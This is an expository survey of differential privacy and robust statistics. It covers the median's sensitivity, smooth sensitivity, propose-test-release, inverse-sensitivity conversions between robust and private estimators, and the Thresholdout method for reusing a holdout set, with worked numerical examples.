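Let every record be a number between 0 and 1, and take the dataset 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Its median is 0. Replacing one 0 with a 1 makes the median 1, so a single record can move it across the whole range. This is consistent with the median's breakdown point of one half, which only implies that one or two bad records cannot push the median outside the range of the good ones. More data does not help, since 501 zeros and 500 ones behave the same way. The global sensitivity of the median is therefore 1 for every odd n, and at ε = 1 the Laplace mechanism would add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to an answer between 0 and 1. The mean has the lowest possible breakdown point, but its global sensitivity on such data is only 1/n.

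Samples rarely have a wide gap in the middle. With 10,001 draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, neighbouring records near the centre are about 0.00025 apart, and replacing one record moves the median by about that much. The median's sampling error is 0.0125, fifty times as large. Iverson and colleagues prove that if η is below one third, replacing a share η of a normal sample of size n moves the median by at most a constant times η + 1/n, with high probability.

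| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Gross-error sensitivity, normal population | Infinite | 1.25 |
| Breakdown point | 1/n | About 1/2 |
| Largest effect of one replacement, typical normal sample | Unlimited | About 2.5/n |
| Global sensitivity, records between 0 and 1 | 1/n | 1 |

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011) point out in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* that if an algorithm adds noise in proportion to the local sensitivity of the dataset at hand, the amount of noise reveals information. For example, the dataset 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 has local sensitivity 0, because no single replacement changes its median, so the algorithm would publish exactly 0. Its neighbour 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 has local sensitivity 1, so the algorithm would add noise and almost never publish exactly 0, which means that anyone who sees a 0 can rule out the second dataset.

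### Smooth sensitivity

Nissim and colleagues, who first presented their solution in 2007, replace the local sensitivity with a quantity that changes only gradually from one dataset to the next. The smooth sensitivity of f at S is

SS(S) = max over all datasets S′ of e^(−ξ·d(S,S′)) · LS(S′),

where d counts the records that differ, LS is the local sensitivity and ξ > 0 sets how fast the effect of distant datasets fades. Taking S′ = S shows that SS is at least as large as LS. Moving from S to a neighbour changes every distance by at most 1, so SS changes by a factor of at most e^ξ. With five records, SS is 1 for the dataset 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, e^(−ξ) for 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and e^(−2ξ) for five zeros.

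Chaudhuri and Hsu (2012), in *Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation*, state one form of the mechanism, which publishes f(S) plus Laplace noise of scale 2·SS(S)/ε, with ξ = ε/(2 ln(1/δ)), and satisfies (ε,δ)-DP. Half of ε covers the difference between the two medians, which is at most SS(S). The other half covers the difference between the two noise scales, which matters most in the tails, and δ allows for the rare outputs so far out that half of ε isn't enough.

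Suppose that 601 of 1,001 records are 0 and the rest are 1. It takes 100 replacements to reach a dataset where one more can move the median from 0 to 1. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ξ is 0.036 and SS is e^(−3.6), or 0.027. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.08, and rounding the output almost always gives the correct median.

Nissim and colleagues show how to compute SS efficiently for the median. After k records have been replaced, replacing one more can move the median across k + 1 neighbouring gaps in the original data. In the normal sample of 10,001 records, SS is therefore roughly the maximum over k of (k + 1)·0.00025·e^(−ξk), which occurs near k = 1/ξ. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0075, which is less than the sampling error. At ε = 0.1, it is about 0.7, almost a hundred times as much, because the smaller ε increases both SS and the multiplier 2/ε. Asi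 and colleagues note that general conversions based on smooth sensitivity lose a factor of about 1/ε compared with their own, which uses the inverse-sensitivity mechanism.

### Propose-test-release

Smooth sensitivity also requires a known range. If records can take any value, some dataset at a finite distance has unlimited local sensitivity, and SS is infinite. Dwork and Lei avoid this by letting the algorithm decline to answer. Their method, propose-test-release, finds a private median in these steps:

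1. Estimate the spread of the data with a private version of the interquartile range, the distance between the upper and lower quartiles.
2. Divide the line into bins whose width depends on this estimate. The width is the proposed bound on sensitivity.
3. Count how many records would have to change to move the median out of its bin, and add Laplace noise to the count.
4. If the noisy count is too small, repeat the test with the bins shifted by half a width. If that fails too, output "No Reply".
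5. Otherwise publish the median plus Laplace noise in proportion to the bin width.

The count has a global sensitivity of 1, however sensitive the median is, so the Laplace mechanism makes the test private and a refusal reveals no more than the guarantee allows. An error occurs only if the test passes when a single replacement could move the median out of its bin. Suppose each step uses ε = 1 and the noisy count must exceed 15 to pass. A true count of 1 then passes with a probability of about 4 in 10 million, which δ accounts for.

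The algorithm almost always returns no answer for the dataset 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. For the normal sample of 10,001 records, a bin width of 0.03 is enough. In one of the two grids, the median lies at least a quarter of a bin width, or about 30 records, from the nearest edge, so the test almost always passes. The published median then has noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. A smaller ε again increases the noise in two ways, because the test needs wider bins and the last step multiplies the width by 1/ε.

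Dwork and Lei describe their algorithm as the first private one for the median that does not need the data's range in advance. They argue that little is lost when the algorithm refuses to answer, since a statistic that one record can change drastically gives little information about the dataset as a whole. But an analyst who needs the median of a dataset with two separate clusters may never get it.

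### Estimators with bounded influence

These repairs start from a robust statistic. Chaudhuri and Hsu prove that some robustness is unavoidable. For any distribution F and any private algorithm with ε below 0.35 and a sufficiently small δ, there is a distribution G close to F such that the algorithm's average error on F or on G is at least of the order of

gross-error sensitivity / (εn).

The theorem measures sensitivity with a contamination share of about 1/(εn) instead of an infinitesimal one. G is F with that share of its mass moved to the most influential point. Samples from F and G can be matched so that, with probability at least one half, they differ in few enough records for group privacy to force similar output distributions, so the algorithm cannot be accurate for both F and G. The theorem has to allow for two distributions because an algorithm that always outputs T(F), whatever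 the data, is private and exactly right for F.

Accurate estimation under pure DP requires a bounded range as well as bounded influence. If the true value can lie anywhere in an interval of length R, Chaudhuri and Hsu show that some distribution gives an average error of at least R/(4(2 + e^(εn))). If there are more than e^(εn) well-separated possible values, an accurate algorithm must put at least half its probability near whichever one is right. Since any two datasets differ in at most n records, group privacy would then require it to put at least e^(−εn)/2 near every wrong value too, and these probabilities would add up to more than 1. For R = 1,000,000, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the error is at least 11, even for populations spread evenly over an interval of length 2, whose sample median is accurate to about 0.03. At ε = 0.05 the bound is negligible.

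Avella-Medina (2019), in *Privacy-preserving parametric inference*, turns bounded influence into a practical recipe for M-estimators. These are the solutions θ of an equation Σψ(x_i, θ) = 0. With ψ = x_i − θ the solution is the mean, and with the sign of x_i − θ it is the median. Huber's estimator lies between the two and clips x_i − θ to the range from −c to c. Avella-Medina computes the gross-error sensitivity from the data and adds normal noise with standard deviation

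gross-error sensitivity × 5√(2 ln n · ln(2/δ)) / (εn).

Under smoothness conditions, the gross-error sensitivity divided by n is close to the smooth sensitivity, and the factor √(ln n) makes up for the difference. For normal data with known standard deviation 1, Huber's estimator with c = 1.345 has a gross-error sensitivity of about 1.64. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10,000, the noise is 0.013 and the sampling error is 0.010. With n = 100,000, they are 0.0015 and 0.0032.

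The noise grows only as 1/ε, but the guarantee requires a minimum sample size that grows as 1/ε². The guarantee does not cover the median, because the median's ψ is flat apart from one jump. The conditions must also hold for every possible dataset, and Avella-Medina acknowledges that users who cannot see the data may be unable to check them. He mentions Dwork and Lei's "No Reply" as one remedy.

Avella-Medina concludes that DP is a weaker requirement than bounded influence. Suppose we estimate a normal mean with Huber's estimator but let its clipping threshold c grow as ln n. The noise needed for privacy still shrinks faster than the sampling error, so it eventually adds almost nothing to the total error. But if a fixed 1 per cent of the records are extreme outliers, they can shift the estimate by about 0.01·ln n, which grows without bound as n increases. DP is stricter in one respect, because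 it must hold for every dataset. However, at a fixed ε it protects against changes to only about 1/ε records, a share of the sample that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

### Empirical sensitivity

The median's small movements on normal data raise the question of how insensitive an accurate estimator can be. Iverson and colleagues answer it for the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution with unit variance in every direction. They consider estimators whose mean squared error is of the best possible order, d/n, whatever the true mean. If an adversary may replace a share η of the records, then for some true mean the empirical sensitivity, as a root mean square over samples, is at least of the order of

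η + √(ηd/n).

The term η arises because the estimator must follow the true mean. Two normal distributions whose means are η apart overlap except for a share of about 0.4η, so one can pair a sample from each such that the two usually differ in fewer than ηn records. An adversary can then turn one sample into the other, which moves an accurate estimator's answer by about η. This argument works only when ηn is at least of order ln n. For fewer replacements, Iverson and colleagues let the adversary shift a few random records by a constant, which is almost impossible to distinguish from a tiny shift of all the records.

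The other term arises even without maliciously chosen records. An accurate estimator's variance across samples must be of order d/n for some true mean, or the estimator could not track the mean. Suppose we divide the sample into 1/η blocks of ηn records each and replace one block with fresh draws from the same distribution. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the variance is at most half the sum, over the blocks, of the average squared change from such a replacement. The average squared change per block must therefore be at least of order ηd/n.

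With n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.001 in one dimension, so the adversary's choice of values matters more than the estimator's ordinary variability. The terms are equal at d = 100, and variability matters more in higher dimensions. The median achieves the bound in one dimension, up to a constant. For general d, Iverson and colleagues adapt an estimator that searches for a plausible clean dataset close to the one it receives, and it matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. The search is computationally infeasible for large problems. The efficient version guarantees only η + √(η√(d/n)), which is about 0.04 instead of 0.02 at d = 100, and no one knows whether an efficient estimator can do better.

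### The accuracy lost to stability

Iverson and colleagues assume accuracy and prove a lower bound on sensitivity. Chakraborty and colleagues instead fix a level of stability β and calculate the smallest possible mean squared error. Worst-case stability means that replacing any record in any dataset moves the estimate by at most β, on average over the algorithm's randomness. Average-case stability means that, for any n + 1 records, the two estimates obtained by leaving out one random record, or a different random one instead, differ by at most β on average.

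The average here is over records, not datasets, so the median is still unstable on some datasets. From 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, leaving out a 0 gives a median of 1 and leaving out a 1 gives a median of 0. Two random choices of which record to leave out give different medians half the time, so β is at least 1/2. The same bound holds for any dataset with equal numbers of zeros and ones.

When records lie within a distance r of zero, the required stability hardly affects accuracy until it reaches a threshold, beyond which accuracy collapses. The sample mean has worst-case stability 2r/n and a squared error of order r²/n. If β is below r/(10n), no estimator does substantially better than ignoring the data, under either definition. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate the transition exactly for worst-case stability in one dimension. For β up to 2r/n, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error is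 the larger of

(1 − nβ/(2r))²·r² and r²/(√n + 1)².

With n = 10,000, requiring β to be 10 per cent below 2r/n raises the squared error from about 0.0001r² to 0.01r². The best estimator multiplies the sample mean by 0.9, which causes a large bias if the true mean is near r.

The two definitions diverge when the data have heavy tails. Suppose that we know only that the average of X² is at most r². An average-case β of 24r/n still permits the best possible squared error, of order r²/n. The average change depends on the total size of all the records, and the estimator has to shrink the sample mean only when this total is unusually large. Worst-case stability instead requires discarding every record larger than nβ/2, because any one of them could be the record that changes. This introduces bias, and the smallest achievable squared error is of order

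min(r⁴/(nβ)², r²) + r²/n.

To bring it down to r²/n, β must be of order r/√n, which for n = 10,000 is a hundred times r/n.

Chakraborty and colleagues also convert between stability and pure DP in one dimension. If a deterministic estimator has worst-case stability β, adding Laplace noise of scale β/ε makes it ε-DP and increases the squared error by 2β²/ε². This conversion often gives the best possible rate. For bounded data, the sample mean has β = 2r/n, so the added error is 8r²/(nε)², which matches the known optimum up to a constant. For the heavy-tailed class above, choosing β to balance the bias against the noise gives r²/(nε), which is also optimal.

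In the other direction, if an ε-DP algorithm always returns a value between −r and r, its average output on a given dataset is an estimator with worst-case stability r(e^ε − 1). This conversion is often loose. With n = 10,000, obtaining the sample mean's stability of 2r/n this way requires ε = 0.0002. No algorithm that private can do substantially better than a constant guess, whereas the sample mean has a typical error of at most 0.01r.

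## Converting robust estimators into private ones, and back

Smooth sensitivity and propose-test-release both turn the median into a private statistic, but their noise grows much faster than 1/ε as ε falls. A different mechanism avoids this by counting how many records would have to change to produce each possible answer. It can make any robust estimator private, and group privacy gives a conversion from private estimators back to robust ones. Together, the two conversions show how close robustness and privacy are to being equivalent.

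### Scoring an answer by the changes it needs

The Laplace mechanism adds noise to a number. The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007, chooses among candidate answers of any kind. The analyst gives each candidate t a score q(S, t), where higher is better, and the mechanism outputs t with probability proportional to

exp(ε·q(S, t)/(2Δ)),

where Δ is the largest change in any candidate's score between neighbouring datasets. Replacing one record changes each of these weights by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Dividing by the sum of the weights turns them into probabilities, and this sum also changes by at most e^(ε/2), so the mechanism is ε-DP. For example, if the candidates are the options in a poll, a single vote changes each count by at most 1. With ε = 1, an option with six more votes than another is e^3, or 20, times as likely to come out as the winner.

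To make an estimator f private, let len(S, t) be the smallest number of records in S that one must replace to make f return t. The inverse-sensitivity mechanism is the exponential mechanism with the score −len(S, t), so the probability of t is proportional to

exp(−len(S, t)·ε/2).

If S and S′ are neighbours, one can get from S′ to any third dataset by going through S, which takes one more change than starting from S. The score therefore has Δ = 1 for every f, including functions with very large global sensitivity. Asi and Duchi (2020), in *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy*, showed that mechanisms of this kind are optimal or nearly optimal on each individual dataset for a large class of functions. For several classes, including continuous real-valued functions, these mechanisms also outperform smooth sensitivity on every dataset.

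If a sample has an odd number of records, moving its median up past j records, including the median itself, takes j replacements. With ε = 1, an answer that needs ten more replacements than another is e^−5 (about 0.007) times as likely.

In the sample of 10,001 normal records discussed earlier, neighbouring records near the centre are about 0.00025 apart. The output is roughly the median plus Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε records. Its standard deviation is 0.0007 at ε = 1 and 0.007 at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.0075 and 0.7 for smooth sensitivity. The new guarantee is also pure DP, whereas the earlier one needed a positive δ. Pure DP still requires a bounded range of candidates, but the range can be very wide. A value beyond all the data becomes the median only after 5,001 records are changed, so its weight is e^−250 at ε = 0.1, and even a range of 10^100 would have a negligible effect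 on the output.

The mechanism also handles the difficult dataset 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, where changing one entry can move the median from 0 to 1. If 0 and 1 are the only candidates, the mechanism returns the correct median, 0, with probability 0.62 at ε = 1. With 601 zeros and 400 ones, moving the median to 1 would take 101 changes, and the mechanism returns 1 with probability of about 10^−22.

### From a robust estimator to a private one

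Asi and colleagues prove that this construction works whenever f is robust. Suppose that f is deterministic, returns points in a d-dimensional ball of radius R, and is robust to a contamination fraction η with error α, except with probability β over the sample. Because f may not take every value, the mechanism gives each candidate the score of the best point within a small distance α₀ ≤ α. If

η ≥ 2·[d·ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β)]/(nε),

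the result is ε-DP and has error at most 4α, except with probability 2β. Roughly, f must withstand a contamination fraction of d log(R)/(nε).

The proof compares volumes. Candidates within α₀ of f(S) need no changes and have weight 1, so the total weight is at least the volume of a ball of radius α₀. Candidates that need more than ηn changes have a weight below e^(−ηnε/2). They all fit in a ball of radius R + α₀, whose volume is (R/α₀ + 1)^d times that of the small ball. The probability of picking any of them is therefore at most

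(R/α₀ + 1)^d · e^(−ηnε/2),

and the condition on η keeps this below β. Any other candidate lies within α₀ of f(S′) for some S′ that differs from S in at most ηn records, and robustness puts f(S′) within α of the truth. This argument in fact gives an error of at most 2α.

When n = 10,000, R = 1,000, α₀ = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 1, f must withstand 51 changed records in one dimension, or 0.5 per cent of the sample. In 50 dimensions it must withstand about 1,180, or 12 per cent. At ε = 0.1, the number for 50 dimensions would exceed the sample size, so the theorem requires more data.

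To estimate the mean of a normal distribution with unit variance in every direction, Asi and colleagues use the Tukey median. This is the point with the greatest depth, where a point's depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any plane through it. Its error under contamination is of order √(d/n) + η, so the private version has an error of order √(d/n) + d/(nε), up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate under pure DP. The same conversion gave the first pure-DP algorithms with near-optimal error for linear regression on normal data and for principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most. For principal component analysis, it reduced the best earlier pure-DP error from order d²/(nε) to order d/(nε).

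Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, found the same conversion independently. They use the estimator's error at every contamination level instead of a single one, which gives a sharper count of the records needed. For the normal mean with error α, the count is of order

d/α² + (d + ln(1/β))/(αε) + d·ln(R)/ε.

The factor ln(R) now multiplies only d/ε, so a poor initial guess of the range costs little when α is small.

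### From a private estimator to a robust one

The opposite conversion leaves the algorithm as it is. Suppose that an ε-DP algorithm is inaccurate with probability at most β on clean samples. An adversary then replaces k records after seeing the data, but without seeing the algorithm's random choices. The inaccurate answers form a set of outputs, so group privacy applies to them and

Pr[inaccurate on the altered data] ≤ e^(kε)·β.

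With β = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for 50 changes and 0.02 for 100. It reaches 1 and guarantees nothing near 138 changes, which is 1.4 per cent of the records in a sample of 10,000.

Robust statisticians usually want protection against a constant share of bad records. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, point out that group privacy provides this if the failure probability β is small enough. To withstand corruption of 5 per cent of 10,000 records at ε = 0.1, β must be below e^−50, or about 2 × 10⁻²². Running a private algorithm r times and combining the answers multiplies ln(1/β) by roughly r, but simple composition also multiplies ε by r, so the tolerable number of changes, ln(1/β)/ε, stays roughly the same.

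Many optimal private estimators nevertheless achieve tiny failure probabilities with few extra samples. The sample size given above for the normal mean has a term proportional to d + ln(1/β), so reducing β to e^−d only doubles that term. If ε is small enough for this term to dominate, n is about 2d/(αε). By group privacy, the estimator then tolerates nearly d/ε changed records, or about α/2 of the sample. No estimator with error α can tolerate more than a constant multiple of this fraction, because contaminating a fraction η of the records forces an error of order η.

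A positive δ weakens the conversion. Georgiev and Hopkins track the failure probability across k neighbouring datasets, adding δ at each step, and obtain the bound e^(kε)·(β + kδ). With β = δ = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.1 and 50 changes, the bound is 0.0076, about fifty times the bound for pure DP. Protecting against a constant share of bad records therefore requires δ to be exponentially small as well, far below the values in common use.

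The same theorem also shows that some private estimation is hard, because if no algorithm of a certain kind can be robust, then none of that kind can be private with a very small failure probability β. Georgiev and Hopkins apply this to estimating a mean vector with only s non-zero entries out of d. Without requiring robustness or privacy, about s·log d records are enough. Under a conjecture about the difficulty of finding hidden cliques in random graphs, a robust estimator that runs in polynomial time needs about s². An efficient private estimator with a small β is partly subject to this requirement. If α and ε are constant and β is e^(−s), it needs at least about s^(4/3) records, leaving out logarithms, whereas private algorithms without a limit on running time need only about s. Georgiev and Hopkins conjecture that efficient private estimators also need about s². For s = 300 and d = 1,000,000,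 ignoring constants, this would be 90,000 records instead of the 4,100 given by s·log d.

A second example is learning parity functions, which indicate whether an even or odd number of certain bits are set. Polynomial-time private algorithms can learn them from clean examples, but one with optimal dependence on β would also learn them from examples with false labels, which is NP-hard.

Covariance testing requires the extra data even with unlimited computing power. Testing whether a d-dimensional normal distribution has uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance takes about d records, but any test that withstands contamination of a constant fraction of the records needs about d². A private test with failure probability e^(−εd²) therefore also needs about d² records.

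### Equal error rates and unequal sample sizes

Asi and colleagues combine the two conversions into an equivalence. Consider a one-dimensional quantity between −1 and 1, and suppose that ε is well above (ln n)/n and that the error of even the best ordinary estimator shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. Then the smallest possible error under ε-DP is, up to a constant factor, the smallest possible error against a contamination fraction of order

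(ln n)/(nε).

The failure probabilities on the two sides differ slightly, but both have the form 1/n^c. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the fraction corresponds to about 92 records, ignoring constants. It also follows that the inverse-sensitivity mechanism, applied to a suitable robust estimator, matches the best private algorithm up to a constant factor. The proof takes an optimal private algorithm, treats it as a robust estimator and converts it back, which is not a practical way to design an algorithm.

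In d dimensions the two error rates can differ by a factor of about d. For the normal mean with d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, contaminating a fraction 1/(nε) of the data adds an error of order 0.0001, while pure DP adds about 0.01. As with a wide range in one dimension, the gap arises because a pure-DP algorithm must give every distinguishable candidate some probability, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with d.

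Even in simple problems, the sample sizes required for privacy and robustness can behave very differently, despite the equivalence. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies tests that decide which of two known distributions produced the data. Changing ε by a constant factor changes the sample size of the best private test by at most a constant factor. For the best robust test, a small increase in η can multiply the sample size n by a power of n. This seems to contradict the equivalence, because the conversions apply to tests as well as to estimators.

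An example from earlier work on private testing shows how corrupted data can increase the number of records needed to tell two distributions apart. Each record takes one of three values, with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 0.5 under the first distribution and 0.002, 0.509 and 0.489 under the second. On clean data about 1,000 records are enough, ignoring constants, because the first value can only come from the second distribution. An adversary who may replace 0.3 per cent of the records can usually remove every occurrence of that value. The test must then rely on the small difference between the other two probabilities, which takes about 10,000 records.

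The private test also needs about 1,000 records at ε = 1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.1, but between those values the number of records, n, rises smoothly, in proportion to 1/ε. The conversions match a contamination fraction η with 1/(nε). Because nε stays at 1,000 over this range, η stays at about 0.001. The gradual rise in n as ε falls therefore corresponds to a jump in n at a single value of η.

Vallinayagam and colleagues show that, because of this instability, a robust test designed for slightly less contamination than the data contain can fail completely, however large the sample. They also show that no general method can make a robust test slightly more robust by using a constant factor more data. Such a method exists for privacy, where running the test on a random subset of a larger sample lowers ε.

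### Running the conversion in polynomial time

The inverse-sensitivity mechanism is fast for the median because it can pick a gap between neighbouring records with the appropriate probability, then pick a uniformly random point in that gap. In general, though, scoring even one candidate seems to require searching all the datasets that could produce it. There are also far too many candidates to score one by one. For example, a grid with 100 values for each of 50 coordinates has 10^100 points. The conversion can therefore take exponential time even if the robust estimator is fast.

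Hopkins and colleagues overcome both obstacles for normal distributions with the sum-of-squares method, which replaces a hard system of polynomial equations with an easier problem. To ask whether t changes are enough, they introduce an unknown clean dataset X′ and an unknown w_i for each record, with the constraints

w_i² = w_i, Σ w_i = n − t, and w_i·X_i = w_i·X′_i.

The first constraint makes each w_i either 0 or 1, and the others force X′ to agree with the observed data in at least n − t records. Further constraints require X′ to resemble a normal sample. Solving this system exactly may be infeasible, so the relaxed problem requires only a consistent set of "averages" for all low-degree products of the unknowns, in which the average of any square is at least zero. These averages need not come from any real dataset, but semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can find them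 in polynomial time.

The new score of a candidate mean is the smallest t for which such averages exist and place the mean of X′ close to the candidate. Changing one record still changes the score by at most 1, so the algorithm remains private. It also remains accurate, because the proof that the robust estimator works uses only low-degree polynomial inequalities, which the relaxed averages also satisfy. The candidates with a score of at most t form a convex set, and there are fast methods for estimating the volume of such sets and sampling from them. The algorithm can therefore first draw a score, then a candidate with that score.

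The table compares the resulting sample sizes with those of earlier polynomial-time algorithms, leaving out constants and most logarithms. Learning the whole distribution means estimating the mean and covariance well enough that the probability of any event is off by at most α. R bounds the length of the mean, and κ limits how far the variances may be from 1.

| Task | Earlier polynomial-time algorithms | Hopkins and colleagues |
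|---|---|---|
| Mean, pure DP | The smaller of d/(α²ε) and d^1.5/ε | d/α² + d/(αε) + d·log(R)/ε |
| Whole distribution, pure DP | About d³ | d²/α² + d²/(αε) + d²·log(κ)/ε + d·log(R)/ε |
| Whole distribution, (ε,δ)-DP and robust | d^3.5·log(1/δ)/(α³ε) | d²/α² + d²/(αε) + log(1/δ)/ε |

For d = 100, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the number of records in the last row falls from about 10^11 to 1.1 million. Most of this improvement is specific to algorithms that are both private and robust, since earlier efficient algorithms that were private but not robust needed only about 1.4 million.

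The same method now covers people who contribute many records each. Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, consider n people who each supply m draws from an unknown distribution over c categories. Neighbouring datasets differ in one person's entire contribution. Their pure-DP algorithm is the first to run in polynomial time with the optimal number of people, up to logarithmic factors:

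n ≈ c/(α²m) + c/(α√m·ε) + c/ε.

With c = 1,000, m = 100, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, each term is 1,000, so about 3,000 people are enough. An analyst could instead protect single records and rely on group privacy to cover each person's 100 records. This would require ε = 0.01 per record. By the same formula with m = 1, the analyst would then need about 1.2 million records, from 12,000 people.

The saving has a counterpart in robust statistics. Two distributions that are hard to tell apart from single draws are about √m times easier to tell apart from batches of m, so an adversary must corrupt more people to disguise one as the other. The main difficulty was finding a suitable score, because a clean sample should have the right variance for each of the 2^c subsets of categories. Kamath and colleagues replace these conditions with a single condition on a matrix, and the score is the number of people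 whose contributions one must discard to satisfy it.

### When an optimal robust estimator is not enough

The analysis of Hopkins and colleagues assumes that contamination could move the estimate anywhere within a ball whose radius is the estimator's worst error. They show that this can be far too pessimistic. Suppose that the aim is to estimate every coordinate of a normal mean to within α. The general theorem then requires about

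(log d)/α² + d/(αε) + d·log(R)/ε

records. An adversary who controls a share η of the sample can move one coordinate by about η, but cannot move all of them that far at once, because the whole vector can only move by about η in the 2-norm. A robust estimator that respects this limit has far fewer reachable answers than the ball contains. For such an estimator, the middle term falls to d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)) + √d/(αε). With d = 1,000, α = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and R = 1,000, the total falls from about 1.1 million to 220,000, ignoring constants. An optimal worst-case error in each coordinate is thus not enough to guarantee an optimal private estimator.

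The conversion is also harder when the mean has no known bound. In that case, no estimator can limit its error once half the records are corrupted, and pure DP is impossible. The conversion can still give (ε,δ)-DP if it excludes candidates that need too many changes, but privacy then depends on robustness, as accuracy already did. Hopkins and colleagues therefore require the estimator either to behave well around each dataset or to reject that dataset. Asi and colleagues need robustness only on typical samples, because their version first runs a private test in the style of propose-test-release. The test measures the distance to the nearest dataset on which the estimator is unstable, and this distance is generally hard to compute.

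Sometimes the private estimator needs a robust estimate of the sample mean rather than the population mean. This happens in Bayesian estimation, where the analyst starts with a prior distribution for the unknown mean and updates it with the data. If the prior is normal with mean zero and variance σ² in each direction, the best estimate is the sum of the records divided by n + 1/σ², which is the sample mean moved somewhat towards zero. A private algorithm can only match this estimate's accuracy by closely approximating the sample mean. An ordinary robust estimator of the population mean is not accurate enough, because its error may be as large as the sampling error.

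Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, therefore build a robust estimator of the clean sample's mean, although the sample mean is not robust. They then apply the conversion of Hopkins and colleagues. With unlimited computing time, the private estimate is within d/(nε) of the Bayesian estimate, up to logarithmic factors. Their polynomial-time version adds an error of d^(3/4)/(√ε·n^(3/4)). For d = 100, n = 10,000, ε = 1 and σ² = 1/n, these errors are about 0.01 and 0.03, and the Bayesian estimate is typically 0.07 from the truth. Chen and colleagues also give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can remove the additional error when the failure probability is about e^−d.

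## A holdout set reused by an adaptive analyst

The estimators in the previous sections are for questions fixed before anyone looks at the data. In practice, analysts look at one result and then decide what to ask next, which makes their work adaptive. The standard precaution is to set aside part of the data as a holdout set and use it only to check conclusions drawn from the rest, the training set. This works for the first check, but if the analyst changes a model after seeing its holdout score, the new model depends on the holdout data. Its holdout score may then no longer indicate how well it does on new data. Differential privacy offers a remedy, even when the records are not about people and do not need to be kept secret.

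Most of the theory concerns queries that give each record a value between 0 and 1 and ask for the average value in the population. A classifier's accuracy is one example, where a record's value is 1 if the classifier labels it correctly and 0 otherwise. If an analyst fixes k queries in advance, the averages on a sample of n records are all accurate to within about √((ln k)/n). Smith explains that adaptive queries can push the error to the order of √(k/n). For n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, the two expressions equal about 0.03 and 0.3.

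### An experiment with random labels

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem on data with nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 attributes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a label, +1 or −1, from a fair coin. Half the records formed the training set and half the holdout set. A simulated analyst then built a classifier in four steps:

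1. Compute each attribute's correlation with the label (the average of attribute times label) on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. Keep the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation of pure chance.
3. Of these, select the k attributes with the largest correlations on the training set.
4. Add up the selected attributes, reversing the sign of those with a negative correlation, and predict the sign of the total.

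With k = 500, the average accuracy over 100 runs was above 63 per cent on both sets. The true accuracy is 50 per cent, because no attribute is related to the label.

A short calculation reproduces the 63 per cent figure. By chance alone, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass step 2, and their holdout correlations average 0.0153 in absolute value. The total for a holdout record therefore has a mean of 500 × 0.0153, or 7.6, in the direction of the correct label, and a standard deviation of √500, or 22. A normal variable with this mean and standard deviation has the right sign 63 per cent of the time. Step 2 builds the holdout set's random noise into the classifier, even though it looks like a safeguard. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation and the bootstrap would not help, since they too would use the same data to select the attributes and to test the result.

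### Thresholdout

Their solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can use the training set freely but must send every query to Thresholdout, which has a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. It works as follows:

1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T.
2. For each query, compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set. Compare the difference between them with the noisy threshold plus fresh noise of scale 4σ.
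3. If the difference is smaller, return the training average.
4. If it is larger, the query has overfitted the training set. Return the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, reduce B by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

This procedure is differentially private with respect to the n holdout records. Replacing one of them changes each difference in step 2 by at most 1/n. Suppose that a series of queries passes the test and the next one fails. After the replacement, the same results occur if the noise on the threshold is 1/n higher, so that every earlier query still passes, and the noise on the last query is 2/n lower, so that it still fails. Each shift adds 1/(2σn) to ε, regardless of the length of the series. The noisy answer in step 4 adds another 1/(σn). Each failed query adds 2/(σn) in total, and queries that pass add nothing. With n = 10,000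 and σ = 0.01, each failure adds 0.02.

In the experiment, Dwork and colleagues set T to 0.04 and used normal noise with a parameter of 0.01. An attribute's correlations on the two sets typically differ by only 0.014, so Thresholdout would nearly always return the training value and the analyst would learn almost nothing about the holdout set. The resulting classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout set, but its reported accuracy could be off by up to 0.04, because Thresholdout returns the training accuracy when the two accuracies are that close. In a second experiment, 20 attributes had a mean of 0.06 times the label, which allows an accuracy of at most 61 per cent. The analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout did not keep the analyst from finding real patterns.

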